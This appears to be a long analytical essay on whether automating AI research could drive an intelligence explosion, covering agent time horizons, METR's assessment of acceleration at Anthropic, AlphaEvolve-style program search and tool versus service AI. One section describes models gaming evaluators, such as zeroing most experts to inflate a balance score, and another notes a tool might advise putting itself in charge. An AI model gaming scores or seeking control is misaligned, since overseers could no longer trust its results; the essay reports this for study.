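| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | a year later | about 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | a year after that | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled three times in a year, which matches Anthropic's figure of one doubling roughly every four months. Under the earlier trend, each doubling took seven months. The value for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, because METR was running out of tasks long enough to measure it. Extrapolating the four-month trend from that value gives a time horizon of 64 hours, or eight working days, for the best agents by December 2026.

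A 50% success rate is also a low standard. A laboratory could not let an agent do research unsupervised if the agent failed half of its long tasks. Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at 80% success, but the time horizons are necessarily shorter.

Better models seem to be behind much of this progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, looked for acceleration in four measures and found strong evidence of it in three, including METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The data fitted best with separate trend lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for other models. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Mathematics tests mostly require a worked answer, not an agent. Since both measures sped up with reasoning models, the models themselves are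 probably the common cause.

In everyday research, people still help agents a good deal. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The word "intern" seems about right, since OpenAI looked at tasks that agents had completed successfully over the previous six months and that would take a person four to eight hours, and found that somebody had stepped in at least once in more than half of them. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

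Anthropic uses a stricter definition of success, which excludes sessions in which the user had to correct the agent. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude graded the sessions, and the mix of tasks changes over time.

The most direct figure for autonomy comes from Anthropic, which reported that by August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, cites this figure in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*. The growth is very fast, but people still did, or closely supervised, about three quarters of the work.

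### Execution and judgement

An agent that carries out experiments well may still be bad at choosing them. Anthropic has tested Claude on both abilities, and it is much better at carrying out experiments.

Anthropic tests execution by giving each new model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asking it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't imply that real training runs would speed up 52-fold. The test also requires little judgement, since Anthropic decides the goal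 and how it is scored in advance. A program that generates variations and scores them automatically, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, can work on the same kind of problem.

To test models' judgement, Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It then showed various models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

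These figures overstate the models' ability, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments at which the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, at which the researcher's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a model wins 64% of the weak moments and 20% of the strong ones, it wins more than half overall only if roughly 68% or more of all moments are weak. Most good researchers presumably choose badly less often than that. This calculation ignores how much each choice matters, but it suggests that as of spring 2026, Claude was more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement.

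Agents can already direct a whole project if the project has a clear score. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, and shared their findings with other agents working in parallel. Their score was how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers who spent about a week on the problem.

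The agents spent 800 hours on this, far more than two people can work in a week, but the computing cost only about $18,000. The result is therefore partly due to the agents' labour being cheaper than people's, which one would expect to matter in an intelligence explosion. Two important limits are that the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, and that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Choosing a problem whose score is meaningful is a large part of research judgement, and the agents did not have to do it here.

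Anthropic has two replies to the objection that this remaining work matters most and that an agent without judgement is only a capable assistant. The first is that AI rarely advances through great insights. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. Even if Claude never develops good research judgement, people could spend most of their time setting directions, which is only a few per cent of the work, and each of them would steer far more research than before. The second is that judgement may be just another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

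The first reply supports a large speed-up but not an unlimited one. If people keep 5% of the work, the bottleneck formula limits research to 20 times its current speed. People's share may also grow, because easier experiments create more options to choose between. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. The second reply is more favourable to an explosion, and the rise from 51% to 64% gives it some support, but five months of progress on a test that favours the models is weak evidence.

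### From more code to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much faster research would become as a result. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

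Kwa starts from a standard formula in economics:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 50%, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If code increases 8-fold and other work stays the same, research output increases by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa also tried other values and calculated, for each one, how much AI would have to speed up coding to produce eight times as much code, given that researchers also change how they divide their time.

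| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent on coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.6 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column barely changes. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, it must have become extremely fast, which leaves researchers a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, AI must have sped up coding less, but researchers now do more of it.

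The calculation also helps show how strict the human bottleneck is. With an elasticity of zero, as in the bottleneck formula, people who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code, because their other work would then fill the whole day, but Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much code as before. Kwa thinks it reasonable that AI speeds up coding by less than 23 times and that researchers still spend more than 17% of their time on it, so he puts the elasticity at 0.5 or more. At exactly 0.5, even infinitely fast coding could raise a researcher's output only 4-fold, while at 1 there would be no limit.

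All this assumes that the extra code is worth writing. Kwa gives three reasons why it might not be:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial in early 2025, a rough central estimate was 1.8 times as many.
- People ask for barely useful code that they would never have written by hand, such as a web page that displays the dependencies between a project's tasks.
- Writing code with AI is fun, so researchers may do more of it than is good for their research.

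If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa estimates a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, or about 1.8 to 2.1 after also correcting for the longer code. His central estimate is about 2.5.

Raising researchers' output speeds up AI research by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that progress depends on research labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. With computing power fixed, 2.8 times the research labour gives about 1.8 times the progress. To double the pace, researchers would need to be 3.5 times as productive. An 8-fold increase in code might therefore make research less than twice as fast.

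Researchers' own estimates are usually higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in October, informal polls on the company's chat system gave an average of 12 times for its most capable internal model. Such answers are weak evidence. In METR's early trial, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, among other things, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Even an accurate answer would measure how quickly one person works, not how quickly models improve.

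### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks (standard tests of AI models), training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free. METR had scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

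Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR added that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

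| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had in the previous two. But the confidence interval is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR found that most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The lowest estimates from these alternatives show hardly any acceleration.

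The lower figure for all developers has two possible explanations, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Unreleased models push the estimate in the other direction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a reader who sees only public models could put the acceleration down to a single jump, when Mythos Preview arrived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that newer internal models make that explanation hard to sustain and raise the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.)

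METR also looked for the cause of the acceleration, and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the most obvious explanation other than AI. It thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. Brinsa mentions one researcher who thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more ideas.

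The 80% is a share of the increase, not of all progress. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI then raises it to 2 times, a factor of about 1.7. This is close to the 1.8 that Kwa's method gives for the effect of coding agents. The two estimates start from different data, benchmark scores and lines of code, so their agreement is mildly reassuring, though both are uncertain enough that it could be luck.

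Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR states that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for the conclusions. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, and the bottlenecks matter most for whether the acceleration will continue. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but METR could not publish the analysis behind that conclusion.

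There are also some reasons to be suspicious of the process. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work. But METR was free to criticise Anthropic and did so. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's judgement that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration". In that report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's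 models of July 2026 may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Their conclusion is more convincing because they changed their minds after seeing private data. So the doubling is probably real, at least on well-specified tasks, although the public benchmark scores alone would not establish it.

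### Autonomy or better models

Agents supply much of the extra labour at Anthropic and OpenAI, but their autonomy may not produce the whole gain. The same models might have sped up research almost as much by answering questions and writing code on request.

The history of Anthropic's code output gives some evidence on both sides. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic reports that it began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste. This fits the view that the harness matters, since the harness lets Claude run code. But models also improved in 2025, so the two effects are hard to separate. The next jump seems to be due more to a better model. By Kwa's account, output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when Anthropic probably had Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and rose to 5.8 times in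 the first quarter of 2026, with Mythos Preview. Claude could already run code before that jump. The change was mainly that it could work longer before it needed help, and a better model can make that possible without a new harness.

Some autonomy is clearly useful. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. A growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. Nobody can approve every step of four agents while also doing other work, so these agents must work on their own at least some of the time. However, an hour of agent work is not necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's, so this ratio does not measure how much research the agents add.

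High autonomy, however, cannot explain most of the doubling. METR dates the faster progress from October 2025, but in about March 2026 AI systems still did only 1% of Anthropic's research and development with no more than high-level supervision. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood even in October 2026 that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon. So Anthropic seems to have roughly doubled its pace mainly with agents that people directed fairly closely.

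A laboratory could get a clearer answer from a randomised trial in which all its researchers had the same model but only some could use it as an agent. Such a trial may now be hard to arrange. METR wanted to repeat its trial of developers with and without AI, but Kwa explains that a randomised trial was impossible because the developers preferred to use AI. Researchers who run four agents at once would probably be just as reluctant to go back to copying and pasting.

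Without such a trial, the evidence supports only the claim that the leading laboratories are speeding up AI research with agents. It is much weaker evidence that they needed agents to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents, so they would have had good reason to build them and use them in-house even if another arrangement could have sped up research just as well.

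## Improvement by search and automatic scoring

One such arrangement, evaluator-guided program search, already exists. A language model proposes changes to a program, a second program scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Nobody approves the individual steps, but the model doesn't plan a research project either. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025. It has shortened the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on.

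### The algorithm

A user gives AlphaEvolve a working program, however crude, and marks the parts that it may change. The user also supplies an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores, and can add background such as equations or research papers. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, the system then repeats six steps:

1. Pick one stored program as the parent and a few others as inspiration.
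2. Put their code and scores into a prompt that asks for an improvement.
3. Send the prompt to a language model, which returns lines to find in the parent and lines to replace them with.
4. Make these replacements to produce a new program, the child.
5. Run the evaluator on the child.
6. Store the child with its scores and go back to step 1.

When the computing budget runs out, the output is the best program found.

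The database keeps good programs of different kinds as well as the top one, because if step 1 always picked the top program, the search would soon be refining a single idea. If the model makes a change that breaks the program, the change gets a bad score in step 5 and has little influence on later rounds. The evaluator can also start with easy tests, so that only promising children get the longer ones, which may take around 100 hours of computing.

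The idea is older than language models. Researchers have evolved programs since at least the early 1990s, but they used handwritten rules to change the code, and such rules are hard to design well. Neural architecture search, which became popular in the late 2010s, applied the method to AI. A search program generated layouts for a neural network, trained each one and kept those with the best test results. This could produce a better image classifier, but the classifier could not help design the next network.

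In 2023, DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to propose changes to programs, and found new mathematical constructions. It evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, needed millions of samples from the model, and gained nothing from larger models. AlphaEvolve evolves files of hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and works better with better models. That last difference is essential for an intelligence explosion, because gains in the models can compound through the search only if better models improve it.

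### Results at Google

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on mathematical problems and on Google's own computing systems.

| Target | What the evaluator measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix-multiplication code for training Gemini | Running time on AI chips | 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Assignment of jobs to machines in data centres | Performance in a simulator | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
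| Code for a step called attention in a large model | Running time | 32% faster |
| Multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers | Number of multiplications | 48 instead of 49 |

AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for dividing large matrices into smaller blocks. Half of the matrix sizes in the data were used to guide the search, and the other half was used to test whether the rule worked on new sizes. This took days, whereas engineers had previously needed several months.

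The bottleneck formula also explains why making this code 23% faster shortened training by only 1%. The code must have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even infinitely fast code would have saved only about 5%.

The data-centre result is a formula a few lines long. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if most of its processor is idle, and the formula places jobs so that this happens less often. Google tested it on recent data that the search had not used, then installed it in all its data centres.

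AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices using fewer multiplications. The method taught in schools needs 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. In 56 years, nobody had found a method of the same general kind that needed fewer than 49 and worked for complex numbers. AlphaEvolve started with a standard optimization program and improved it through 15 successive changes until the program found one.

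The first result is a small but real case of AI improving AI, because Gemini models generated the changes that made training later Gemini models cheaper. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and say that feedback from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next takes months.

### Whether AlphaEvolve is an agent

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced AlphaEvolve as an agent. If that is right, AlphaEvolve seems a poor example of progress without agents. But the three conditions in the definition of an agent apply differently to each part of the system.

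| Part | Pursues a goal over many steps | Chooses its own actions | Reacts to results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | No | No, it follows a fixed rule | Yes, scores affect which programs it supplies |
| Language model | No, each call is separate | Only the content of an edit | Only to scores in the prompt |
| Evaluator | No | No | No |
| Code that runs the loop | Only by repeating it | No, the order of steps is fixed | No |
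| Whole system | Yes | Only which edit to try next | Yes |

No single part meets all three conditions. The whole system meets two easily and the other weakly. It can choose among endless possible edits, but it can't decide to read a paper, run a side experiment or question the evaluator. Like other programs that call a model in a fixed sequence, it fits OpenAI's definition of an agent but not Anthropic's.

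However, the argument about the singularity concerns *mature* agents, and AlphaEvolve is not mature by any of these definitions. It can work for a long time without help, but only on problems for which somebody has already defined a way to score solutions. So AlphaEvolve shows that AI can improve AI without mature agents, even if Google is right to call it an agent.

### Successors in 2026

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast data store), when similar work had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and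 Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that Klarna's search went through nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Klarna's gain was much larger than Gemini's 1%, probably because Google's engineers had already optimized their code more heavily. Google sells AlphaEvolve, so its examples presumably leave out the failures.

Simpler systems can also succeed. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) presents a single script that makes one model call per round and keeps no database of past programs. The script broke ten records for packing circles into a shape, at a cost of $28.

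The success of such a simple system raises the question of how much evolution contributes. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had a comparison with random search on the same budget. In a related check on AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues had the model keep working from the original program instead of from its best descendants, and results were worse on both problems they tried. Keeping and varying the best programs therefore seems to help, at least for AlphaEvolve.

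Newer systems give the model more control. In AgentDiscover, developed at Texas A&M University (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent runs the search. It decides which past attempts to look at, tests ideas before submitting them, and changes strategy when it gets stuck. A separate server does the scoring so that the agent can't tamper with it.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared AgentDiscover with four other systems, all using Claude Opus 5 with the same budget. The task was to make a program run in as few cycles (steps) as possible on a simulated chip. Because the model stays the same while its control over the work changes, this is a small version of the comparison that the leading laboratories have not published.

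| System | What directs the search | Cycles after $25 | After $50 | After $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | Fixed rules | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Mostly fixed rules | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |
| EvoX | Rules that change when progress stalls | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | An agent | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| AgentDiscover | An agent | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any of the others did with $100. But CORAL, which also lets an agent direct the search, did worse than EvoX, so autonomy can't be the whole explanation. Farahbakhsh and colleagues think AgentDiscover beat CORAL mainly because it better manages what the agent reads and remembers. For example, it regularly restarts with an empty context, which lowers the cost and makes new ideas more likely.

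AgentDiscover also attempted eleven other tasks, using an older model. It tied with the best of the three non-agent systems on two tasks and beat it on the other nine, but by less than 5% on eight of those nine. All of these results come from single runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

On this evidence, agents make search more efficient and somewhat better, but the older method still achieves most of the improvement. This fits the view that agents speed up the process but aren't necessary for it. It also gives laboratories a good reason to use them. Google seems to be moving toward using agents too. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) uses teams of agents and computer-checked proofs to improve algorithms for quantum computers.

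### Self-play

AlphaEvolve's gains reach the next Gemini model only after engineers install them, but self-play needs no such step. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, which let it find better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network to predict those better moves and the winner of the game. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated. The rules of the game determined who won, so nobody had to judge the moves.

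This loop can go beyond human knowledge. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who worked on these systems, recalls that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor, rediscovered the standard corner openings during its 40 days of training. People had refined those openings over thousands of years. The program later replaced some of them with better ones of its own, which professional players now study.

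AlphaZero might count as an agent during a game, since it pursues a win over many moves. But it did not design its own training procedure, which stayed the same however strong the player became. Getting better at Go did not help AlphaZero invent a better learning algorithm or a faster chip, and it could not improve beyond perfect play.

Program search could gain self-play's main advantage if it also improved the model. During an AlphaEvolve search, the stored programs get better but the language model doesn't change. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next model on the search's results, so that it can do unaided what its predecessor could do only with a long search. This would closely resemble AlphaZero's cycle of search and training. TTT-Discover already trains its model on each problem while trying to solve it. The skills learned would also be more useful than skill at Go, because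 programming helps with building AI. But the method would still need problems that can be scored automatically, and AI research has no fixed rules for judging success as Go does.

### What an explosion would require

Wen (2026) points out in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeating a search many times does not make it recursive self-improvement. Wen finds some limited cases in which gains make later gains easier, but none in which improvement reliably accelerates.

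AlphaEvolve's effect on Gemini's training does feed back, so one can estimate how fast it would compound. Suppose that a full cycle takes three months at first, and that every cycle makes the next one 1% shorter. The cycle times then add up to

3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300 months

so growth would be singular, but only after 25 years. After ten years, cycles would be only about 1.7 times as fast as at the start. If each cycle shortened the next by 10% instead, the total would be 30 months.

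Neither figure is a forecast. Even 1% per cycle may be optimistic, because training is only one part of the cycle and there is a limit to how efficient code can become. But better models should find larger improvements, and a company can run many searches at once. The difference between 25 years and two and a half shows how much the timeline depends on finding large gains repeatedly. Faster code alone probably can't supply them. The search would also have to find more capable models, which requires an evaluator of general capability.

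The nearest thing to an automatic score for a model's general capability may be how well it predicts text it has not seen. This score changes smoothly and usually improves as models become more capable. But a laboratory has to train a model before it can measure the score. AlphaEvolve can need thousands of scored candidates, and nobody can afford thousands of full-sized training runs. A search would have to use small models, and its discoveries might not work on large ones.

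Approximate evaluators can reduce the number of real evaluations a search needs. *Janus* (2026) evolves them alongside the programs and checks them against a limited number of real evaluations. It matched an ordinary search with 59% fewer real evaluations. That saving is useful, but far too small to make up for the cost of full-sized training.

The score must also reward partial progress. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). It did well when small improvements led to a good answer, but sometimes struggled when they did not. A test of whether a program can make an important scientific discovery might give every early candidate a score of zero, leaving the search with nothing to build on.

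### When the score is not the aim

A search that is good at raising a score will also find ways to raise it without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) documents a case from AI engineering. Some large models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for any given input. A balancing program spreads the experts across chips so that no chip is overloaded while others sit idle. A language model tasked with improving such a program achieved a high balance score by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, which meant ignoring most of the load.

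Someone who reads the code can catch a trick this crude, but subtler ones may go unnoticed and distort the results. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found a loophole in an evaluator for a signal-processing task that earlier work had used. With the original evaluator, AgentDiscover scored 0.93 and its nearest rival 0.82. After the researchers fixed the evaluator, the scores were 0.79 and 0.78, which eliminated most of AgentDiscover's apparent lead.

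Evolutionary search makes scoring errors worse. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a cheating program with an inflated score can become the parent of many others, until the rest of the search is practically worthless. In an improvement loop, one flawed evaluator could similarly affect every later generation of models.

The two main defences against cheating have different implications for agents. *Let the Barbarians In* recommends restricting the search to small edits, which makes cheating rarer but rules out some good ideas. *Effective Harness Engineering* has a separate agent read each successful program and reject the ones that cheat. This keeps the search broad but makes it depend on an agent again. That agent doesn't need to be very mature, since it handles one short task at a time, but it must understand what the user really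 wanted.

### The work left to people

AlphaEvolve does only the search. People decide what to improve, write the evaluator and install the result. Google Cloud tells customers to define the problem, choose how to measure success, run the search and deploy the winning program. The software company JetBrains uses AlphaEvolve to speed up its products. Its director of engineering, Dmitrii Batkovich, says, "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision." At Google, human experts checked that the faster attention code was correct for every possible input.

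AI could do some of this work without anyone building a mature agent. For instance, a language model can draft an evaluator on request, and separate AI services might handle other parts of the research. *DUET* (2026) improves the grader together with the system it grades. But if both can change, they may come to agree more without the work getting better, so something outside the pair still has to check the results.

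How much people slow the loop depends mostly on how hard it is to write the evaluators. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. If 100 engineers each set up one problem every working day, they could start about 25,000 searches a year, and people would hardly be a bottleneck.

Other problems take far longer to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often discovered what they wanted only after seeing what the system produced. If each problem took six months, the same 100 engineers could set up only 200 a year. Speeding up a piece of code is usually easy to score, but an intelligence explosion would depend far more on making models better at research, which is much harder to score.

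## Superintelligence from tools and services

AI might improve itself to superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any person's) without a mature agent if separate AI tools could also do the work that people still do for a program search, such as choosing the problem and writing the evaluator. Holden Karnofsky suggested in 2012 that even very advanced AI could give advice and leave people to act on it. In 2019, Eric Drexler described a more ambitious arrangement in which a large collection of limited AI services does the research.

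### Karnofsky's map program

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of superintelligent agents. He thought it had neglected tools. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage, which uses Google Maps as its example. The program considers several routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings.

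Karnofsky held that a tool and an agent differ only in their last step. Both work out which action would maximize some quantity, given a set of data. The agent then takes that action, while the tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. In most software, working out the action is separate from the last step, so programmers can build either one. Karnofsky thought that tools should be "our default picture of how AGI will work".

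He was writing about safety, but a tool of this kind could also drive an intelligence explosion. Engineers could ask it how to train a more capable model, follow the advice, and put the same question to the new model. The difficulty is that D would lack the data the tool needs. Google Maps can find a route without driving it because somebody has already mapped the roads, but there is no comparable record of which training methods work. The engineers would have to run experiments to find out and give the tool the results, perhaps thousands of times.

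Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He argued that a really good planner would look much like an agent on the inside. It could not score every possible action, since even Google Maps doesn't check every route. He gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They succeeded by working out the structure of the puzzle and inventing new software. He concluded that a planner that outdid them would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

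This is a good reason to think a powerful tool would be hard to build and possibly dangerous. But it isn't an objection to an intelligence explosion driven by tools, because such an explosion would need a planner that can do original computer science.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could judge the advice. The full explanation for a move recommended by the chess computer Deep Blue is a search tree with billions of branches. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can check without help that the protein will fold as predicted. This problem matters less in AI research, where engineers can try a training method on a small model and measure the result without following the reasoning behind the method. They might still miss a flaw that their tests don't cover.

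Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what programmers prefer to build. Karnofsky expected software to make suggestions because most software does. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without human approval. Computers move data around in memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust the fuel mix without input from the driver. We notice the programs that give advice because those are the ones we interact with. Human input, he argued, is usually too slow or too unhelpful to be worth seeking.

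A tool might even recommend that an agent replace it. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the user's resources include the AI itself, so the best plan for reaching a goal may be to put the AI in charge of it. If a laboratory asked a tool how to speed up AI research, an honest answer could be that the tool should run the laboratory. But the laboratory could reject this plan and ask for the next best one, which might be fast enough.

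### Drexler's services

With Karnofsky's tool, people still have to carry out every plan. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, assigns most of this task to other AI systems. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, sees a parallel with nanotechnology, where Drexler promoted precise manufacturing over self-replicating machines, much as he promotes an industry of AI services over a self-improving machine.

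A service is a bounded task, such as translating a document, that a system performs for a person or another program. The system uses limited resources, delivers its result and stops. Drexler calls his model "comprehensive AI services" because the services would eventually cover every task that people can do, including developing new services. He regards the ability to develop new services as general intelligence, even though no single system would have all of it.

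Drexler's argument for an explosion is short:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up those parts too.

AI progress then speeds up AI progress. The first step is an assumption, but anyone who expects superintelligence probably accepts it. The conclusion doesn't rule out agents, because an agent could automate some of the tasks. To argue that agents aren't necessary, Drexler adds that the tasks are only loosely connected and that none requires competence at everything. Today, different groups of people design chips, write benchmarks, search for better network layouts and improve training algorithms, and AI improves even though no one researcher could do all of these jobs.

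Drexler concludes that services are a shorter path to an intelligence explosion than the single self-rewriting agent many writers had imagined. He argues that such an agent would need all the abilities that the services provide, and that "drawing a conceptual boundary around a system does not simplify its contents". Its builders would also have to fit those abilities together and make the result act independently.

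He also distinguishes learning a task from performing it. A human translator had to learn to translate, but a translation program need not contain the software that trained it. The program can improve without modifying itself, because its developers can pool data from every copy in use, train a better version and release it.

### One improvement, step by step

Suppose that users of a coding service complain that it forgets instructions from early in a long session. In a system built along Drexler's lines, the repair might go like this:

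| Stage | What the services do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A monitoring service finds the same complaint in thousands of sessions | Nothing |
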